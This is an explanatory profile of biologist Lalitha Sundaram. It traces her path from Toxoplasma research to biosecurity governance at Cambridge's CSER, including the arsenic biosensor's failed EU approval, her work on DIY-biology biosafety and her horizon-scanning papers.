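# Lalitha Sundaram: from laboratory biology to biosecurity research at Cambridge

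## Who is Lalitha Sundaram, and how did she come to biosecurity?

Lalitha Sundaram is a biologist at the University of Cambridge who studies how governments and scientists manage the risks of biotechnology. She has worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) since 2017. Her profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*, also lists a post at Cambridge's Centre for Pandemic Risk Management. Before she studied the rules for engineered organisms, she worked for a team that had made a bacterium meant to detect arsenic in well water and had to find out which rules applied to it.

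A few terms recur in her work. *Synthetic biology*, often called engineering biology in British policy, is the design and building of biological parts and organisms for a chosen purpose. *Biosafety* means measures that prevent accidental exposure to biological material or its accidental release, such as sealed cabinets and sterilising waste. *Biosecurity* means measures against theft, misuse or deliberate release, although in British policy it also covers natural outbreaks and invasive species. *Responsible research and innovation* means involving affected people and considering questions of value from the start of a technology's development.

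A *global catastrophic biological risk* is the risk of a biological event, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, that does severe harm worldwide. Some definitions are stricter. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says a global catastrophe must also endanger humanity's long-term future, and counts existential risks as the most extreme cases. CSER, an interdisciplinary research centre at Cambridge, studies existential risks and ways to reduce them. Sundaram works on biological risk, one of the centre's subjects.

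### Training and early posts

Sundaram grew up in Geneva and read Natural Sciences at Cambridge, specialising in genetics, according to Jesus College, Cambridge, in *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*. The dates of her posts come from a CV on the website of the European Forum Alpbach, a conference in Austria. She was a senior laboratory technician in Cambridge's Department of Pathology from 2012 to 2014. She stayed in the department until 2016 as a research associate on the Arsenic Biosensor Collaboration, a joint project with the University of Edinburgh. She then held a fellowship at King's College London on emerging biotechnologies and global health in 2016 and 2017. The CV dates both her PhD and her start at CSER to 2017.

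The Jesus College profile instead puts the doctorate first, before she became interested in synthetic biology and joined the biosensor project. Both versions can be right. A booklet from early 2015, for a fellowship she held that year, describes her PhD research in the past tense and lists the biosensor project as her current job. The Alpbach CV says she had passed her viva, the oral examination, subject to corrections. Most likely, she had done the laboratory research by early 2015 and finished the degree about two years later, working on the biosensor in between.

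### The parasite and the infected cell

Her doctoral research was on *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that can live only inside other organisms' cells and can infect any cell with a nucleus. It reproduces sexually only in cats. Other animals, including humans, catch it from raw meat or cat faeces, and most infections cause no symptoms. *Metabolic changes to host cells with Toxoplasma gondii infection* (Gallego-López, Contreras Guzman and colleagues, 2023) reports that 10% to 90% of people have antibodies to it, depending on the population.

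Once inside a cell, the parasite settles in a bubble of membrane, where it feeds on the host's nutrients and interferes with the host's signals. In her thesis, *Toxoplasma gondii-mediated Host Cell Transcriptional Changes Lead to Metabolic Alterations* (2017), Sundaram asked whether it also does so through the host's microRNAs. The cell copies active genes into messenger RNA, which serves as the template for proteins. MicroRNAs are much shorter pieces of RNA that don't code for protein. They attach to messenger RNAs and reduce how much protein the cell makes from them, so a parasite that could change a few microRNAs could adjust many of the host's genes at once.

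There was already reason to think so. In *Toxoplasma gondii Infection Specifically Increases the Levels of Key Host MicroRNAs* (2010), Zeiner, Norman and colleagues had found that infection raised the levels of certain important host microRNAs. They used microarrays, which detect RNAs the experimenter chose in advance. Sundaram used high-throughput sequencing, which reads whatever RNA is in the sample, and studied messenger RNA and microRNA together.

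She infected cells with one of two strains of the parasite, at various ratios of parasites to cells, and followed them for 43 hours. Sequencing machines read the RNA as millions of short fragments. Software then matches each fragment to the gene it came from and counts the fragments for each gene. A gene with many more fragments in infected cells than in uninfected ones has become more active. The result is a long list of genes, which means little by itself. The next step, shown in the data files that accompany the thesis, *Research data supporting PhD thesis*, was to take the genes whose activity had risen after 24 or 43 hours for each strain and check them against a catalogue of known pathways. A pathway is a chain of reactions in which genes work together, and if many of the genes fall in one pathway, the infection has probably altered that process.

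Several of the altered pathways also go wrong in tumours. This led Sundaram to develop the idea that the parasite may behave as an "intracellular tumour". Healthy cells with enough oxygen break glucose down completely and get a great deal of energy from it. Many cancer cells stop early and turn the glucose into lactate even when oxygen is plentiful, which biologists call the Warburg effect. This yields less energy per molecule, but it is fast and leaves material for building new cells, both of which could be useful to a parasite multiplying inside a cell.

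According to the thesis's title, infection leads to changes like the Warburg effect, but in the abstract Sundaram only "contemplates" that hypothesis, based on gene activity. Higher activity in the genes for breaking down glucose is a good sign that a cell is breaking down more glucose, but it isn't a measurement of it. Later work has measured it more directly, and the idea has held up fairly well, with complications. Gallego-López and colleagues found that glucose inside infected cells fell and that lactate fluctuated. According to the 2025 review *Exploring glycolytic enzymes in disease*, the host's glucose-processing enzymes rise early in an infection and decline late in it, so the comparison with a tumour may fit only one stage. *PI3K/Akt/mTOR signaling pathway mediates energy metabolic reprogramming and regulates mitochondrial homeostasis* (2025) treats the Warburg effect in infected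 cells as established, but leaves open whether the accompanying changes in the cell's mitochondria are caused by the parasite or are the host's response. Sundaram's word "subverting" assumes that the parasite causes them.

Jesus College's list of her publications includes none from this research, and neither does her Alpbach CV. By the time she received the degree, she was working on something else.

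### From the bench to the field

The most likely link between Sundaram's work on the parasite and on the biosensor is James Ajioka of the Department of Pathology, who supervised her thesis. He attended a 2015 workshop on the biosensor, and its report includes his photograph of the Cambridge team collecting water in the field. He later wrote a paper on regulation with her.

According to CSER's profile of her, Sundaram's job on the biosensor was to develop the strategy for taking it "from bench to field", with attention to international regulation and to responsible research and innovation. That meant dealing with regulators, charities, aid agencies and the villagers who would use the device. By the time she joined CSER, she had been working on governance for about two years, though only for one bacterium.

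In 2015 she also became a fellow of the Synthetic Biology Leadership Excellence Accelerator Program (LEAP, or SynBioLEAP), a year-long scheme for people early in their careers. The 2015 group had 23 members, according to SynBioBeta's *The Newest Synbio LEAP Fellows* (2015), including company founders, a perfume executive, an analyst from a health security centre, and Kevin Esvelt, who had recently outlined how gene editing could spread a chosen trait through a wild population. Two other fellows, Nicola Patron and Edward Perello, later co-wrote a survey of emerging issues in bioengineering with her. LEAP's booklet, *Synthetic Biology Leadership Excellence Accelerator Program 2015* (2015), describes her broader interest as how synthetic biology could benefit communities in low- and middle-income countries and contribute to development ethically and sustainably.

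Each fellow worked towards a "strategic action plan". According to LEAP's review of its first five years, a plan sets out a problem where biotechnology meets the public interest and the steps its author would take to resolve it. The programme gave small grants to some of them. Sundaram's plan, dated 2016, is titled *Synthetic Biology in a Global Context: Regulation, Standards, and Best Practice*. It is the earliest work of her own on governance in either of her publication lists, and she has continued to work on the subject.

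### The King's workshop report

The main publication from her time at King's is *Synthetic Biology Biosensors for Global Health Challenges* (Smith, Marris and colleagues, 2017), a report with four co-authors that describes a one-day workshop and draws lessons from it. The workshop took place in London on 13 October 2015, before her fellowship began, and she spoke there for the arsenic project. About thirty people from synthetic biology, regulation, charities and the social sciences discussed the arsenic biosensor, which existed as a working pilot, and a sensor for the schistosomiasis parasite, which a team at Imperial College London had barely begun to develop.

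Much of her talk was about data. The team planned a phone app that would send each test result, with the well's location, to a central database. Officials would find that useful, but a contaminated well can bring stigma on the people who own it or drink from it. Sundaram pointed out that the law also differed between countries. Bangladesh's Water Act of 2013 made it a crime to withhold information about water quality, while Nepal's Right to Information Act of 2007 exempted private health data and anything that might disturb relations between castes or communities. The team would probably give households, villages and district officials different levels of detail. Someone asked how a test would help people who could not afford to treat their water. She replied that awareness, testing and mitigation had to go together, and that even without treatment a family could learn which well to drink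 from and which to keep for washing.

The second half of the report is the authors' own analysis. They argue that a biosensor is never a neutral tool, because somebody has to decide who will test, who will see the results and which other remedies will be passed over. They ask researchers to make these choices explicit before building anything, study the place where people will use the device, find out what it might displace, and bring local knowledge into the design even when that is laborious. Their good example is the arsenic team, which replaced a graded colour signal with a simpler traffic-light one after talking to people in Nepal, although the change took a lot of extra engineering.

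They are less comfortable with how the two projects began. Both were entries in iGEM, a student competition in which teams build biological devices. They think the competition has teams start with synthetic biology and then look for problems to solve with it. A team has to commit to a design early to make progress, and funders want early assurance that the design fits the problem, but the team learns what the problem is mostly afterwards, from the people who have it. They don't claim to have a solution, but they ask funders to leave room for teams to change their minds.

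Their argument about regulation bears directly on Sundaram's later work. European law divides activities with genetically modified micro-organisms into contained use, which takes place inside premises with set containment measures, and deliberate release into the environment without specific containment measures. A sealed device full of modified bacteria at a village well doesn't fit neatly into either category. Some participants thought "cell-free" sensors could avoid this problem, because they use the working parts of a cell without any living cell and so fall outside the legal definition of a modified organism. The authors are not persuaded that this makes the sensors safer, since they can still contain DNA that wild bacteria might take up. Regulation can miss risky products and delay nearly harmless ones for years. The authors suggest that assessments should consider social and environmental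 conditions as well as technical laboratory tests.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Sundaram's own thinking. She is the fourth of five authors, and they present the analysis as the product of social science expertise, in which she was not trained. She had also worked for the arsenic project, one of the two under discussion, so both the praise for its team and the criticism of its origins come partly from an insider. That makes the praise less independent, but it gives the criticism some weight.

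The workshop's programme lists her under the Department of Pathology, but the report, published in April 2017, gives her affiliation as CSER, so she had probably moved by then. Biosecurity first appears in her record with that move. The LEAP biography of 2015 does not mention deliberate misuse, and the King's fellowship was about global health. Her post at CSER was in "bio-risk", a wider field, but she brought the same questions to it. When she appeared at the SXSW festival in Texas in March 2018, SXSW's *Lalitha Sundaram* described her as investigating risks, "real or perceived", around technologies such as synthetic biology, with an emphasis on regulation and governance. CSER's profile of her still has the phrase "real or perceived".

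## What did the arsenic biosensor project teach her about regulation?

The Arsenic Biosensor Collaboration ran from 2012 to early 2016 and ended without regulatory approval for its device. *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* (Sundaram, Ajioka and Molloy, 2023) gives a detailed account of what went wrong. It argues that European law has two categories for engineered organisms and that the biosensor fitted neither. James Ajioka, Sundaram's doctoral supervisor, led the biosensor project. Jennifer Molloy, of Cambridge's Department of Chemical Engineering and Biotechnology, had done doctoral research with Oxitec, a company that engineers insects.

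### The wells and the device

In parts of India, Bangladesh and Nepal, people drink well water that contains arsenic. Over the years, the arsenic causes skin lesions, damages almost every organ and can lead to cancer. *Workshop on "Synthetic biology"* (Marris and Jefferson, 2013) quotes an estimate from the Wellcome Trust, which funded the biosensor, that the problem is most serious for about 100 million people. (Claire Marris later worked with Sundaram on the King's report.) Levels can vary widely between wells in one village, so a cheap test is useful.

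Some bacteria have genes that switch on when arsenic is present. The team planned to put such a switch into *Bacillus subtilis*, a harmless soil bacterium also found in fermented foods, and connect it to pigment genes. In the 2013 design, the bacteria would turn green in safe water and violet in dangerous water.

The bacteria had to reach the village alive, so the team built in several barriers meant to stop any that escaped from surviving for long. It weakened the strain's defences against oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage, and its ability to take up DNA from its surroundings. It also made the strain dependent on nutrients it could no longer produce, and limited its ability to form spores, the dormant form in which the species survives bad conditions.

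It would have been difficult for the bacteria to escape. They sat on filter paper with pores too small for them to pass through, under a plastic blister welded to the paper. A hard plastic case surrounded the blister and paper. The user would fill the case with well water, and the case would then seal itself, trapping the bacteria and any water that had touched them. The plastic melted only at temperatures higher than those that kill the bacteria, so a fire would kill them before it opened the case.

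### Contained use and deliberate release

EU law regulates an organism because of how scientists made it, regardless of what it can do. Where people will use the organism then determines whether the rules for contained use or those for deliberate release apply. This distinction goes back to a 1986 European Commission policy paper, and two directives made it law in 1990. It made sense at the time, when engineered microbes stayed in laboratories and factory tanks and the debate about outdoor use was mostly about crops.

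Contained use requires a bench that resists acids and disinfectants, an autoclave (a steam steriliser) on site and protective clothing, even at the lowest containment level. Deliberate release proceeds in steps, from small trials to the market, and other member states can object before a product goes on sale. Most trial permits have been for plants, and nearly all the rest for clinical trials of medicines. Outside food, feed and medicine, Sundaram and her co-authors found only seven products that had reached the market, all of them carnations sold as cut flowers.

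The contained use directive also allows an exemption for micro-organisms that regulators have judged safe enough, as long as people use them under containment. Its second annex is meant to list these micro-organisms, but the list was empty when the biosensor team applied and still empty when the paper came out.

### The application

The team might have been able to avoid most of the European process. According to Marris and Jefferson's chart of the rules, a British developer releasing a product outside the EU had to notify the government of the export, and the importing country was responsible for the risk assessment. But Nepal appeared to have no framework for assessing such a product, and people there told the team that British approval would make things much easier. The researchers also thought it wrong to try out a product in a poor country when no regulator at home had approved it.

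In Britain, then an EU member, the team met the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which handles contained use, and the environment department, Defra, which handles deliberate release. Those present thought a sealed device should not be treated as a deliberate release, so the regulators advised the team to look at contained use. But there would be no autoclave at a village well, so the team decided to seek the exemption.

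In 2013 the project team submitted a dossier to the Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification, which advises the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The committee was satisfied with the genetic and physical barriers, and HSE passed the application to the European Commission's health directorate. The team spent eight months trying to reach the directorate and then learned that it had to resubmit.

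After a meeting with the British regulators, the directorate supplied guidance for the new version. The guidance dated from 2005 and supplemented the 1990 directive, which was no longer in force, but the team revised its application to match. The application then went to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) because EFSA had a standing committee on modified organisms, although nobody intended the biosensor as food or animal feed. Six months later, EFSA reviewed the application and asked for more information.

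EFSA's advice was not binding, and by then the team did not know whether a favourable opinion would be enough to put the strain on the list or whether every member state would also have to agree. The researchers felt that "nobody was comfortable to take responsibility for approval". The grant ran out while they waited. They could not get it renewed because approval was so uncertain, and the team dispersed. The remaining work moved towards a cell-free version, with no living bacteria in it.

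Sundaram's research post on the project dates from 2014, after the first dossier, so her first-hand experience is of the later stages. Some of the trouble was foreseeable before she started. In July 2013 Marris and Jefferson reported that nobody had ever applied for the exemption and that the EU had not yet set up the committee meant to handle it. They expected a vote among the member states. They added that the exemption covered only contained use, so even if an application succeeded, the team might still have had to show that using the sensor in a village was not a deliberate release. Sundaram and colleagues are more optimistic, and think the exemption would have been the right route if it had worked predictably.

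### A van, some dye houses and a fly

A German team got round the problem by putting the laboratory in a van. Its sensor, ARSOlux, uses freeze-dried *E. coli* bacteria that give off light in proportion to the arsenic in the water. The team equipped the van with what the contained use rules require, including protective clothing and waste disposal. The authorities approved a field test in Saxony on condition that a qualified scientist did the testing inside the van. Because the van met the existing standards, the application did not have to go to Brussels. Sundaram and her co-authors think that other countries might accept the same arrangement, but it rules out a test that villagers can buy and use themselves. The field test took place in 2011, but two years later the team was still looking for a country to sell ARSOlux in. In Bangladesh the rules were unclear and the government had more urgent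 problems, such as floods.

Colorifix, a British company that Ajioka co-founded, uses engineered microbes to dye cloth and wanted to grow them inside existing dye houses. This is contained use, but a dye house is very different from an ordinary biotechnology plant. In Portugal the first licence took more than eight months, and the second and third took about a month each. In India the company had to deal with three agencies, and the licence required a biosafety committee on site. Bosnia, which is outside the EU, had banned the use and import of modified organisms. The process there was nearly complete in 2023, after more than three years of meetings and a change in the legal position.

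Oxitec fared worse when it tried to test engineered olive flies in Spain. When these flies mate with wild ones, their offspring die early, so repeated releases should shrink the pest population. The Spanish authorities asked Oxitec to change how it would confine the flies. Three years later they were still not satisfied, and the company withdrew, complaining that it could not even get a modified insect into a field cage.

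The paper's last case is cell-free technology, which some participants in the King's workshop had seen as a way round the law on modified organisms. Sundaram and her co-authors doubt it is that simple, because the contained use directive defines a micro-organism as an entity, "cellular or non-cellular", that can replicate or transfer genetic material, and infectious viruses have already been made in cell-free systems. They leave the question to lawyers and don't expect a clear answer until somebody seeks approval for a cell-free product that isn't medical or veterinary. That applicant may have the same experience as the arsenic team.

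### The argument for contained release

The biosensor team wanted to do what the paper calls "contained release", which means using an organism in the field while keeping it sealed and genetically disabled. The paper proposes that the law treat containment as a spectrum, with conditions that depend on each product's risks. Every developer would apply through a single point of entry, and one or more regulators able to assess any degree of containment would be accountable for the decision.

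They worry that, beyond the loss of one project, researchers who followed the case may go back to conventional laboratory work, or choose a design because it is easier to license even though it is no safer. European rules also influence those of poorer countries, especially in Africa, through trade and historical ties. A regulator there may copy the two categories and then find that they don't suit the devices local scientists are building. The authors want a route to approval that is "navigable and predictable", and are not asking for an easy one.

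The authors acknowledge that all five cases are close to their own work. Ajioka led the biosensor project and co-founded Colorifix, which would gain from simpler licensing, and Molloy had worked with Oxitec. The biosensor team came across ARSOlux while looking for alternatives for its own device. The paper gives only the applicants' account of what happened in Brussels. A study of every such application would be better evidence, although there would be few to study.

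In these cases, regulators gave approval when they could point to premises, even odd ones like a van or a dye house, and stalled when there were none. But it is hard to separate the effect of the categories from indecision. The olive flies clearly came under deliberate release, and their application also stalled. The paper's explanation is that the rules were designed for crops, which should not mix with wild relatives, whereas Oxitec's flies are useful only if they do. That may be why the Spanish authorities found the trial difficult, but they could still have refused it.

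The biosensor also fit one of the legal categories better than the paper suggests. The law defines contained use by its specific containment measures and deliberate release by the lack of them. A sealed case of disabled bacteria has such measures, so it appears to meet the definition of contained use. The law lacked conditions for contained use outside a laboratory. That is a smaller gap than a missing category, and an amendment to the directive's annexes might have closed it.

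The case for an accountable regulator therefore seems stronger than the case for a new category. A law that recognised contained release would not have helped the biosensor if nobody had been willing to decide. The authors would reply that the split caused the indecision, because the EU assigns cases to directorates and committees by category, which leaves nobody responsible for a product that falls between them. This is plausible for a water test that ended up with a food safety body. It explains less about Spain, where an accountable regulator might also have stalled. A deadline for decisions might have helped in both cases, but the authors don't propose one.

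European rules can't fully explain the lack of products. Marris and Jefferson counted 44 trial releases of non-medical modified micro-organisms in the EU from 1991 to 2000, three from 2001 to 2007 and none after that. The United States, with different rules, had 26 from 1998 to 2007 and then none. People told them that regulation was one reason, but also that the microbes had not worked well enough outdoors, that customers disliked genetic modification and that natural microbes could often do the same job. Arsenic sensors also face competition from existing chemical test kits.

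### The case for caution

Marris and Jefferson also make the best case for the regulators. They argue that containment depends on people and institutions as well as on physical and genetic barriers. A laboratory has trained staff, a safety committee, inspections and penalties, and the German authorities insisted on a scientist in the van even though the bacteria were in a sealed glass tube. In a village, containment would have depended on the device alone. Somebody would have had to collect the used cases, and some would have ended up broken or in the rubbish.

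Earlier field trials give some reason for care, because they showed that modified bacteria could survive in small numbers for a long time and led microbiologists to expect that containment strategies designed in the laboratory would work less well outdoors. In one trial in Oxford, though, the bacteria could not compete with the local ones and died out. The biosensor's strain was weaker than its parent and had two layers of plastic around it, so the danger was probably small. EFSA was still entitled to ask for more data before the EU put the first organism on its list. But precaution is a poor excuse for the eight months in which the applicants could not reach anyone, or for guidance that belonged to a defunct directive.

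Hamlyn (2022), a legal scholar at Birkbeck, University of London, makes a different complaint about the same two directives in *Synthesise This*. Hamlyn thinks they deal too narrowly with safety and trade, and that the public should have an early say in what a technology is for. Voluntary measures such as responsible innovation can help, but Hamlyn considers them too weak on their own and wants the law to change too. Sundaram and her co-authors mostly leave such questions to voluntary practice. The King's report, which Sundaram also signed, was closer to Hamlyn's position, since it suggested that the assessments themselves should take social conditions into account. A single regulator would decide on a sensor sooner, but someone would still have to ask whether the village wanted it.

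### Changes since 2023

Since the team applied, Britain has left the EU and can now write its own rules. In 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council, a body that looks for opportunities to change regulation after Brexit, recommended that Britain regulate genetic technologies by product instead of by process. The 2023 paper cites this as a sign that the discussion had begun.

The EU is now negotiating the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the deliberate release directive for micro-organisms on the grounds that the directive was primarily meant for plants. Sundaram and her co-authors had made the same criticism. The proposal includes a faster route to market for "low-risk" micro-organisms. To qualify, according to Applied Microbiology International's briefing *EU Directive on the Deliberate Release into the Environment*,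 an organism must be well characterised, belong to a group that EFSA presumes to be safe, and not have acquired genes of concern, such as those for antibiotic resistance. A disabled *B. subtilis* might well qualify. It would still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Agence Europe's *Genetically modified micro-organisms will continue to be subject to risk assessment* reports that a Commission official assured members of the European Parliament of this in March 2026. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the proposal, citing political urgency.

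The member states and the Parliament have both asked for more safeguards. The Commission wanted approvals to last indefinitely, but Meunier (2026) reports in *The Council of the EU wants to speed up the release* that the member states settled in June 2026 on ten years for a first approval and no limit after renewal. According to Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026), the Parliament voted in November to keep environmental monitoring for every approved micro-organism, narrow the fast route and let countries ban products that the EU has approved. Meunier and Save Our Seeds both oppose the reform. None of this is law yet, as talks on a final text were due to begin on 7 December 2026.

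The reform would change the deliberate release directive but leave the contained use directive, with its laboratory conditions, unchanged. It would not create a category of contained release. If it passes, a team with a sealed sensor may find it easiest to apply for deliberate release, the category that seemed inappropriate to everyone at the British meetings.

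## What has she published at CSER, and with whom?

Two years before the paper on European regulation, Sundaram published a sole-author article about DIY biologists, another group that the laboratory rules were not written for. They do biological experiments outside universities, research institutes and companies, often in community laboratories whose members share the equipment and the rent. In *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (EMBO Reports, 2021), she argued that policymakers should treat these laboratories as a legitimate part of science and pay attention to their norms. The article is good evidence of her own views because most of her other CSER publications have many authors, in three cases more than thirty.

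### Unregulated and unsafe

Part of her complaint is about the terms people use for DIY biology. CSER's summary of *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* lists several, including garage biotechnology, biohacking, citizen science and bio-punk. Some writers treat DIY biology as another name for synthetic biology. Each term suggests something different about what people are doing and whether it is legal. A newspaper could use "biohacker" for both a pensioner studying the yeast in a sourdough starter and a man injecting himself with a home-made gene therapy, and a rule meant for the man might also exclude the pensioner.

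She mainly argues that people who discuss regulating DIY biology tend to overlook how far the laboratories already regulate themselves. In 2011 delegates from regional groups met in London and San Francisco and drafted two codes of ethics, which the movement's website still displays under *Code of Ethics*. Nobody has formally revised either code since, and their only guidance on safety was "Safety: adopt safe practices". Some laboratories went much further. At BioCurious in Silicon Valley, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), everyone who wanted to work at the bench had to take a safety course, whatever their qualifications. A committee reviewed any request to use an organism that was not on an approved list, and could change the experiment or refuse it.

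Sundaram also asks, "If something is unregulated, must it follow that it is unsafe?" She then asks whether oversight necessarily makes practice safer, which her work on the arsenic biosensor had given her reason to wonder about. The questions are fair, but they show only that regulation and safety don't always go together. Finding out whether DIY laboratories are safe requires studying what people do in them, which few researchers had done by 2021.

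The word "unregulated" is also partly wrong in Britain. Genetically modifying an organism requires premises registered for the purpose, so doing it in a kitchen is illegal. Eireiner (2025) reports in *Make your own laboratory* that in 2022 only two British community laboratories, in Cambridge and London, had completed the formal notification.

### The case for licences

The opposing argument is that biology is getting easier faster than the community can learn to police itself, and that a community laboratory's rules don't bind people who never join one. Equipment is cheaper, companies sell gene-editing kits to hobbyists, and people can use AI models to answer many questions that once required a trained colleague.

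Bartlomiej Kolodziejczyk made an early version of this case in a 2017 article for Brookings, an American think tank, warning that most DIY biologists had little or no formal training. When the British government asked for evidence for a new Biological Security Strategy in 2022, he was one of eight people who replied with a paper on DIY biology, as was Clarissa Rios Rojas, a colleague of Sundaram's at CSER. In *Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together*, Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues credit the movement with cheap laboratory robots, science teaching and quick work on Covid-19 tests, and they want its culture of self-regulation to continue. But they think the existing codes are too vague to cover everything DIY biologists do, that people are biased judges of their own projects, and that compliance may be low when nobody checks for violations or punishes them.

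Zulkefli and colleagues report that gene-editing kits for hobbyists turned out to contain drug-resistant, disease-causing bacteria, and that during the pandemic some DIY biologists injected themselves with Covid-19 vaccines of their own design and put the details online for others to copy. They want governments to license DIY biologists, make training in biosafety, bioethics and risk assessment a condition of the licence, and keep a register of people and projects. They point to Australia, which requires a licence for work with certain modified organisms, and to Germany, where genetic engineering outside a certified space can bring a fine of up to €50,000 or three years in prison.

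The contaminated kits are a weak argument for licensing users, since checks on the manufacturer would have dealt with the problem more directly. The home-made vaccines are a better argument, because the people who made them knew the risks well enough to publish long disclaimers, and under a community code, others could only disapprove. Still, *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, a legal review from 2023, considers several calls for stricter oversight and concludes that the current framework, which relies on self-regulation, "appears to be adequate at this time".

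In May 2022, CSER posted on its website the submission by Zulkefli and colleagues, a little over a year after publicising Sundaram's article. The centre evidently has no single position on DIY biology.

### What DIY biologists did in the pandemic

The best test of self-regulation so far came in 2020, when COVID-19 gave DIY biologists a dangerous virus to work on. Thousands of people gathered on an online platform called Just One Giant Lab to develop tests, treatments and protective equipment. For *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023) searched six months of the platform's public discussions for safety-related terms, analysed about 1,300 pages and then interviewed 31 participants. They cite Sundaram's article as one of the histories of the movement's safety efforts.

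Some early proposals were alarming, such as going out to collect swabs, which would have brought the virus into community laboratories. Others objected quickly, and on 11 March the platform's chief executive proposed a biosafety board. By early April its ten members had published fifteen pages of guidelines. They could work so fast because most of them already knew each other from earlier safety projects and they could borrow from a long biosafety handbook that DIY biologists had nearly finished. One member, Todd Kuiken, also co-authored a survey of bioengineering with Sundaram that year. These safety efforts support her claim that the movement had norms worth noticing.

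But the board could only advise. Some members thought that volunteers would not accept orders, and others that the board had no right to give them. Another question was who would be liable if the board approved a project and somebody got hurt. The guidelines appear to have had little effect on daily work. Nine of the twelve project members interviewed knew about them, and eight of those nine had received a small grant from the platform, for which they had to tick a box agreeing to follow the guidelines. None mentioned using them, although most projects stopped before safety became a serious issue.

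Late in 2020, a group that had published instructions for making and taking its own vaccine asked about joining. By then the board had been inactive for months, and nobody carried out a formal review. After a video call with the platform's leaders, the group drifted away. Two people told the researchers that the guidelines had made it easier to keep the group out. Wexler and colleagues point out that such a group can carry on elsewhere, with less contact with people who might restrain it. They conclude that most DIY biologists care about safety and that the board "lacked teeth". The platform had some power because it controlled grants and access, which a loose movement usually does not.

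### Regulators and community laboratories

Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Britain, Canada and Germany between 2020 and 2022. Her paper also cites a 2021 survey of the community in which 76% of respondents had a natural science degree or were studying for one. That is evidence against the view that DIY biologists are untrained amateurs, though a degree doesn't guarantee safety training, and keen members are probably more likely to fill in a survey.

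Canada comes closest to what Sundaram recommends. The Public Health Agency of Canada held national meetings for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020, keeps in touch with their laboratories and relies largely on a "culture of safety" within them. The Canadians praised it highly. One said frankly that the agency had done well because it had added no rules. Several thought community laboratories were too small or too basic to do much harm. A few worried about members of the public coming in without knowing the precautions, but they didn't want more regulation either.

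In Britain the Health and Safety Executive, which had handled the biosensor's first application, has taken a "wait-and-see" approach. It has no regular contact with DIY biologists and relies on others for information, including academics who study them. Most of the British interviewees had never heard from a regulator. The few who had were positive about it, and one organiser found the official guidance on genetic modification better than anything in the United States. The interviewees worried much more about rent than about regulation. Several laboratories had closed, and others, which some members called "zombie spaces", still looked active online but did not answer messages, even from regulators. Their silence would make it hard for a regulator to work through community norms.

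Eireiner found her interviewees through events, laboratories and referrals, and acknowledges that she may have missed people who work alone at home. Community norms are also least likely to reach these people. *Envisioning grassroots science*, a December 2025 study of DIY biologists in the same three countries, describes their wish to govern themselves from the bottom up as still highly controversial.

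Sundaram's argument is strong for community laboratories, where the main danger is an accident and other members can see what is happening. It is weaker for people who work alone, and it has little bearing on people who intend harm, since a code of ethics would not deter them. Her paper's title refers to biosafety, and most of the evidence about norms also concerns biosafety.

### Eighty questions and two scans

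In the summer of 2019 Sundaram joined a group of experts trying to decide which questions about biological security the British government most needed to answer. CSER organised the exercise with BioRISC, a biosecurity project at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, according to the press release *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021).

Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021), in *80 questions for UK biological security*, describe how it worked. The 41 participants came from universities, industry and government, and consulted another 168 experts. Between them they proposed 450 questions. They voted to rank these, and then 35 people met for a day to discuss, merge and reword the leading ones until 80 were left. They sorted the 80 into six themes:

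- bioengineering
- communication and behaviour
- disease threats, including pandemics
- governance and policy
- invasive alien species
- securing biological materials, and preventing misuse

One question was whether social media data could help detect a new disease early. The IET, a British professional body for engineers, highlighted this question in its report. Others concerned made-to-order DNA, the effects of Brexit, weak points in food and transport systems, and how to teach scientists about biological security. The questions were wide-ranging because the group used "biological security" in the broad British sense.

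The result is a research agenda, which lists questions without answering them. It records what one group of experts thought important in 2019, and another group might have chosen differently. A serious but obscure problem could easily lose a vote to a familiar one. The list is more interesting than most because the participants chose their questions shortly before Covid-19, when an international index ranked Britain second in the world for health security. Kemp and colleagues hope other countries will repeat the exercise.

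A horizon scan is a similar exercise that looks for developments that few people have noticed yet. Sundaram wrote *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* with 35 others, including Nicola Patron and Edward Perello, whom she knew from the LEAP fellowship, and Robert Smith, who had led the King's workshop report. Their final list had 20 issues, including the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain and the use in farming of gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population.

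In the Covid-19 scan, also from 2020, Sundaram and 34 co-authors collected 275 ways of reducing transmission without drugs or vaccines, so that governments and organisations could choose among them as lockdowns ended. They did not claim that every option would work.

### The people she works with

Several co-authors recur in CSER's list of her publications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's acting director in 2022, and William Sutherland, a professor of conservation biology who directs BioRISC, co-wrote all three of these papers and two others with her. Catherine Rhodes, who worked on biosecurity at CSER, co-wrote the same three and one more. Luke Kemp, also of CSER, was the first author of the 80 questions and of the bioengineering scan. Sutherland had used exercises of this kind in conservation for years, which probably helps explain why invasive species have their own theme.

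Readers can learn little about Sundaram's own opinions from these papers. When 41 people vote, a question can reach the final list even if one of them thinks it trivial, and outsiders can't tell which questions she proposed or how she voted. The author order doesn't help, because the lists are roughly alphabetical apart from the organisers. Her authorship shows that she took part and was content to be associated with the result.

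### Advice on the Biological Security Strategy

Sundaram also contributed to a reply to the government's 2022 call for evidence, though not the one about DIY biology. Her name comes second out of eleven, but according to a footnote, everyone except Tom Hobson of CSER, who led the work, contributed equally and is listed in random order.

The main proposal in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) was a national body to coordinate policy on biological security. A parliamentary committee had recommended a national centre for biosecurity in 2020, which the government rejected, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had proposed one again in 2021. Hobson and his co-authors wanted their version to give people outside government a larger role and to keep assessing new biological technologies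 as they developed.

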